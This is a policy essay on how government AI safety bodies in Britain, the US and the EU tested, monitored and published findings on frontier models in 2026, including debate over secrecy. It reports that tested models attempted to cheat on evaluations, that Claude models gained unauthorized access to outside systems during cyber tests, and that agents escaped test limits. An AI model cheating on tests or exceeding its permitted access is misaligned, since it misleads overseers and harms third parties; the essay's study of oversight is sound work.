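Tests also wear out, as AISI's narrow cyber suite and Zero Energy both did in 2026, while a survey question about how often people use AI at work can stay useful for a decade. But when a test wears out, officials have still learned from it that models have crossed a threshold. Replacing the test takes work, and AISI could waste less effort if it knew in advance which tests would last. Its research agenda includes predicting new models' results before testing them.

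The more serious complaint is that a model's ability in a test does not show that it will cause harm in the world. AISI largely agrees. In 2024 it warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and in 2025 it said that the greatest risks from new technologies usually come from how people deploy them. Scores can also mislead because models cheat to get them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it.

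Suppose two models can both take over a small company network, but one is available to a few hundred vetted defenders and the other to anyone with a laptop. They might get the same score on a test. The damage they do depends on who has them, how many attacks those people attempt and how quickly hospitals repair their systems, and only monitoring can measure those things.

Monitoring has the opposite weakness, since it usually detects harm late. By the time AI-assisted break-ins show up in national crime figures, some hospitals have already lost their records. A good test gives a minister months of notice, though the danger may never arrive. That early but uncertain warning is worth more for sudden harms that are hard to undo, such as a biological attack. Ministers can wait for real-world evidence of slower harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

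### Risks that start inside the laboratories

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that outside tests have mostly examined models through external interfaces before release, while much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern those models internally. A test shortly before release comes too late for anything that goes wrong during training or in the weeks of internal use that follow.

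The events of 2026 support this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during the company's own cyber evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a case from January 2026. Staff found it only in August, so the developer was unaware of it for about seven months.

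In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, its statement of October 12, 2026, AISI said that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". It proposed to work with developers on better technical practices, which could later become formal standards, and said that it was not seeking to impose requirements. This is a change of emphasis for an institute best known for testing finished models. Drafting good practice also takes staff time away from testing and monitoring.

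OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two weeks earlier, went further in one respect. It said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.) If a leading developer is willing to accept a requirement, AISI may be more cautious than it needs to be.

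Most of what supporters of broad monitoring want to track would not help with the laboratory risks they often cite. Officials cannot learn anything about an agent running on a developer's servers from figures on investment, jobs or chip sales. They need access to what happens inside the laboratory, which they can get in two main ways.

The first is incident reporting. In October CAISSI and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including notifying the government of incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A shared definition lets officials count the same thing each year. But a rise in voluntary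 reports could mean that agents are behaving worse or that companies are being more honest, and officials couldn't easily tell which. The Commons committee listed the lack of mandatory reporting as another of its ten gaps.

Reports also depend on what the developer notices. The other way is to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. GovAI reports that the chief executives of frontier developers have recently committed to hosting such assessments. It recommends that the assessments run continuously, cover at least how internal agents are monitored, what permissions they have and whether the model is aligned, and produce detailed reports at least quarterly. This combines testing with monitoring, because the same evaluator could test a model and check what the company's agents had been doing.

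### Twenty people for one quarter

Suppose a unit has 20 people for the 13 weeks from April to June 2026, or 260 person-weeks, and must choose between two programs. The unit starts with AISI's existing tests and access. The staffing figures are invented, but the findings are real.

The testing program receives eight new models. Each gets a light round of tests, which takes two people two weeks, so the eight rounds use 32 person-weeks. Four models then need standard tests, which take four people two weeks each and use another 32. Two need the deepest tests, which take ten people four weeks each and use 80. That leaves 116 person-weeks, enough for about nine people to work full time on a new cyber range.

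In the monitoring program, five people follow incidents, five follow developers' internal use of AI, four study use by firms and the public, three study jobs, and three keep track of computing power and investment. In early July each team briefs a minister:

| Minister's question | Testing team's answer | Monitoring team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI attack a company network by itself? | Yes, if the network is small and weakly defended; two models have done so in simulation | Only what developers have claimed |
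| When could anyone download such a model? | Perhaps between August and November, if the cyber lag stays at four to seven months | A similar date, from outside data on general ability |
| Have agents broken out of developers' tests? | No answer | No reports so far |
| What are firms letting agents do? | No answer | A rough picture from public data on agent tools |
| Is AI costing jobs? | No answer | Too early to tell from one quarter |

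A minister responsible for hospitals would have learned more from the testers than from the monitors. Together, the first two answers mean the minister should improve defenses before the autumn. The monitors could have found the second answer in published data, but without the first it would have been a weak reason to act. A minister responsible for employment or banking would have preferred the monitors' work, though most of it was still preliminary.

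The third answer, "No reports so far", would have been accurate but dangerous, because it would have wrongly reassured the minister. OpenAI did not disclose its incident until July 21 and Anthropic did not disclose any until July 30, but at least one of Anthropic's cases had happened in January. Instead of waiting for reports, the five people could have asked every developer in April to search its test records for unexpected internet access. That might have turned up a case three months earlier, although Anthropic's first search shows that it could also have failed.

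Staff who track how developers use their own models could provide a different kind of advance warning. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally by late February at the latest, and the public heard of it on April 7. An official who asked each developer every month which unreleased models its staff were using, and for what, might have warned ministers in March. Developers could refuse to answer, but ministers would learn something from a refusal too.

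The best use of the 20 people is therefore probably to put most of them on testing and a few on broader monitoring. Fifteen would run the same tests, and five would work on incidents and internal use. Officials could get figures on computing, investment and jobs from outside groups. This split would delay the new cyber range, because about four people would build it instead of nine, and it would take about eleven months instead of five. Models might become too capable for the range before it was finished. The unit could instead pay a company to build some of its ranges, much as CAISSI worked with Scale AI on a chemistry test, and keep its own staff for work that needs secret information or special access.

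This division wouldn't suit every unit. The EU AI Office can demand incident records, whereas AISI has to ask for them, so the extra evaluators the Office needs could start by checking those records. CAISI has less freedom because it has to compare American and Chinese models on about an eighth of AISI's budget, but it could still use outside data on the adoption of foreign AI and save its few specialists for tests and incident reports. If Britain makes incident reporting compulsory, as the Commons committee wants, the five people working on incidents and internal use would get much more done, and AISI should then move more testers to join them.

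## Publication, secrecy and independence

Hospitals, legislators and allied governments can act on official test results only if they can see them. In June 2026 White House officials reportedly told CAISI, the American center, to stop publishing reports on the models it tests. It released two more in July, both on Chinese models, but appears to have released none between then and early December. Even before June, the public had not seen most of the center's evaluations.

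Whether to trust an official assessment depends on who sees it, who can change it and who appoints the people who write it. A classified report may be honest, and a press office may have softened the findings of a published one. Publishing the underlying data makes softening easier to spot, but does little about a director who avoids an awkward test for fear of dismissal.

### The American center in 2026

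In April the administration dismissed CAISI's new director within days of hiring him. His successor, Chris Fall, had taken over by early May, when CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities.

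Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed a secret threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily. The NSA's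 director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and others had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

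Concern about secrecy extended beyond the administration's opponents. On June 30 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), Budd supported the NSA's work on cyber security but argued that published findings help American researchers and developers, and steer companies away from unsafe Chinese models.

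The White House finished its voluntary testing framework by early August, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has not released the key documents. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office has since declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

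In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that a White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be a looser form of the October plan. By then Fall had resigned, and the head of NIST was also the center's acting director.

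Critics told the AP that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, since a center that answers to the White House may get more attention there but find it harder to deliver bad news.

### What stopped and what continued

Nobody has published the instruction to CAISI, and the public evidence for it comes mainly from the Journal's unnamed sources. Budd's letter does not add much, because its footnotes cite the Journal's story (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). The AP wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, that is too broad:

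| Released in 2026 | Document | Results for named models? |
|---|---|---|
| May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes, Chinese and American |
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Yes, Chinese and American |
| July 23 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Yes, but only the Chinese models |
| October 16 | Incident practices, with the NSA and CISA | No |
| November 24 | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | No |

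The center is asking for comments by February 22, 2027 on its draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Other parts of NIST have kept publishing too. In November, its cybersecurity program released *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a workshop about AI incidents that drew more than 400 people.

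The July assessments show that the June instruction was not a complete ban. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 report on July 8 and released it nine days later (CAISI (2026)). The report gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the center could still publish results for named American models for comparison.

Six days later, the Kimi K3 assessment gave only averages for the leading American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the models were unnamed. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the most capable models finished a simulated network attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Withholding the names probably hid little, because AISI had already published a six-in-ten result for Mythos Preview.

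NIST's list of AI news up to December has no assessment of a new model after Kimi K3. The list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 report, but officials most likely stopped separate reports on American models in June, allowed two on Chinese models in July, and have published none on any model since. Guidance on how to test models and handle incidents continued to appear. The center's loss of its director and other staff could also explain part of the lack of new assessments.

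Some accounts exaggerate what the public lost. ExecutiveGov reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, which doesn't mean that it published them. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) nonetheless credits the center with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations".

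From September 2025 to May 2026, the center appears to have published three evaluations, covering five Chinese models. The two American models it tested with Britain in 2024 bring the total to seven. If each model counts as one evaluation, more than four-fifths of the center's work was already private before the halt. The halt therefore removed a small set of useful reports and the prospect of more.

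### Who can change a finding?

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered one of the center's findings, but the rules against doing so have weakened. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy included a commitment that officials would not suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes. A revision dated August 19, 2026 removed that commitment, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. NPR linked the change mainly to concerns about the Census Bureau, but the policy covers every agency in the department, including NIST.

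The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) still bans both scientists and political appointees from falsification, which includes changing or leaving out results so that the record misrepresents the research. An appointee who changed a model's score from 70% to 40% would clearly break the rule, but one who blocked the whole report for six months might not, because the scientists' own record would still be accurate.

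Complaints could also take a long time to resolve. Where an agency has no procedure of its own, a department official has 14 days to review a complaint. A committee of five employees, chosen by that official, then has 120 days to investigate and another 30 days to report. The official makes the final decision within seven days. That adds up to 171 days, not counting the time to set up the committee.

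The order covers people "at the Department" and others working under agreements with it, but apparently not White House officials who direct the center's work. If so, moving the center's leaders to the White House would put some of the most important decisions outside the department's rules.

### Britain and the EU

AISI is also part of a ministry, now the Cabinet Office, and no statute specifies when it must publish. It shared its results mainly with government and AI companies until it published its first trends report, 25 months after it began testing.

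AISI has since become much more open than its American counterpart. It names the models in its cyber studies and published an embarrassing account of how agents had escaped the limits of its own tests. Its July 2026 study of open-weight models also disclosed some results from internal tests in 2025. These are good signs, but this openness depends on the choices of the people in charge. The public knows about the directors' warning of November 2026 mainly through the prime minister, who was promoting a proposal for a summit.

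The EU relies more on written rules. Members of the scientific panel may not take instructions, and the secretariat must publish their opinions, with some exceptions. But members also sign confidentiality declarations. If the AI Office closed an alert and a member thought this was a serious mistake, the member could discuss public evidence with a journalist but not the developer's confidential test records, which might be the best evidence available.

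The EU probably has the strongest written protection against political editing, while Britain has published the most. In both, the executive makes all the appointments.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing detailed test results can help attackers. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) opposes much of the American system but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Testers may also find a jailbreak that works on a model used by millions of people, or an unpatched software flaw. They should keep those details private until the problem is fixed.

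This argument is much weaker for overall scores. Once a model is on sale, a skilled attacker can find out what it does by trying it. A published score may save the attacker some time, but hospitals can also learn from it that they need to install security updates sooner.

The pattern of publication does not fit the argument very well either. In July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, never refused to develop exploits as an agent, and that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. This information is more useful to a criminal than an average score for an American model whose developer can block users. CAISI was probably right to publish it, since criminals would soon have found out and companies needed the warning. But officials who accept that reasoning for Chinese models need a further reason to withhold similar reports on American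 ones.

American agencies may have a reason to keep test results secret, because their testing depends on developers' cooperation. ExecutiveGov reported that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A company might refuse to do this if a published report on the weakened version could frighten its customers. Such a report could also tell competitors about an unreleased model. The NSA can also contribute secret intelligence about attackers, and a full public explanation of its tests would reveal some of that intelligence.

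It is uncertain how much cooperation would fall. Developers kept working with AISI after it began naming models, which suggests that they accept some publicity. They may worry more about a government that could use a bad result against them. Earlier in 2026 the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes. A developer in such a dispute could reasonably prefer to be judged by a published method rather than in secret.

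### The case for publication

Publication lets outsiders catch mistakes made by officials and companies. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Readers could see both claims, the scores and the settings, and decide whether one test settled the matter. CAISI rarely gives buyers of American models a similar check on developers' claims.

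Errors matter even more when one agency both sets a threshold and applies it, as the NSA's director does under the executive order. If the benchmark gives too little credit for attacks on industrial equipment, a model that could shut down a water plant might fall below the threshold. Outsiders couldn't notice the mistake because they would have neither the score nor the method.

Legislators and other countries also need the results. Hickok criticizes the order for providing no unclassified summary to Congress and no role for the Government Accountability Office (GAO). That criticism is fair, though the GAO still has a general right to see agencies' records. Many security professionals at critical infrastructure companies won't know the results either, even though they have to defend against the attacks. Hickok also expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for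 them. A German hospital group, for example, would have to rely on the judgment of another country's intelligence agency.

The remaining argument for publishing test results is public trust. The AP compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data and set standards. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because AI test results, unlike crash-test scores, could help someone cause harm. The better rule for AI is to publish what users and defenders need and withhold instructions for causing harm.

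### Delays, summaries and outside assessors

Delayed release is the easiest compromise, but the delay has to be short. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, a figure published a month late is about 14% too low. After three months the true value is 1.6 times the published one, and after a year 5.9 times.

Officials could publish different parts of a test report at different times, because a single delay would hold back the scores for too long and release some of the details too soon. They could publish the main scores when a model goes on sale, or within 30 days. They could withhold an exploit until the software's maker has fixed the flaw it uses, and keep the most dangerous biological details secret indefinitely.

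Summaries are useful for results that must stay classified. The NSA could tell Congress every three months how many models it had tested, how many had crossed the threshold and how many developers had fixed the problems it found. These figures wouldn't reveal any test questions. But readers can't check a summary themselves, so somebody independent should compare it with the full results. The GAO could do this with staff who have security clearances, although an intelligence agency would probably resist.

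As another check, the Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of the government's testing standards. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decisions.

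The proposal is a good way to catch technical errors, though it would take some extra time and money. It would be much less effective against political pressure. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them, so a center that contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. The proposal would be stronger if Congress or the GAO chose the assessors. It would also be stronger if the assessors could publish a short statement of any disagreement, because the public would otherwise have to trust two secret reviews instead of one.

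The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to powerful models. Publishing them would cost little and carry little security risk. A water company, for example, could see how to qualify, and competitors could object if the government favored a political ally.

CAISI could start with a public register of its evaluations. Each entry would give the model's name once the model is on sale, the date of the test, the subjects covered, and whether the results are public, delayed or classified. An official who withholds a report would have to sign a one-sentence reason and set a date for reconsidering the decision. NIST, NSA and CISA already advise developers to make information about their own incidents public, in the tenth of the practices they published in October. A register would require less of CAISI than this advice requires of developers,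 and it would show which of the center's more than 40 evaluations the public can read.
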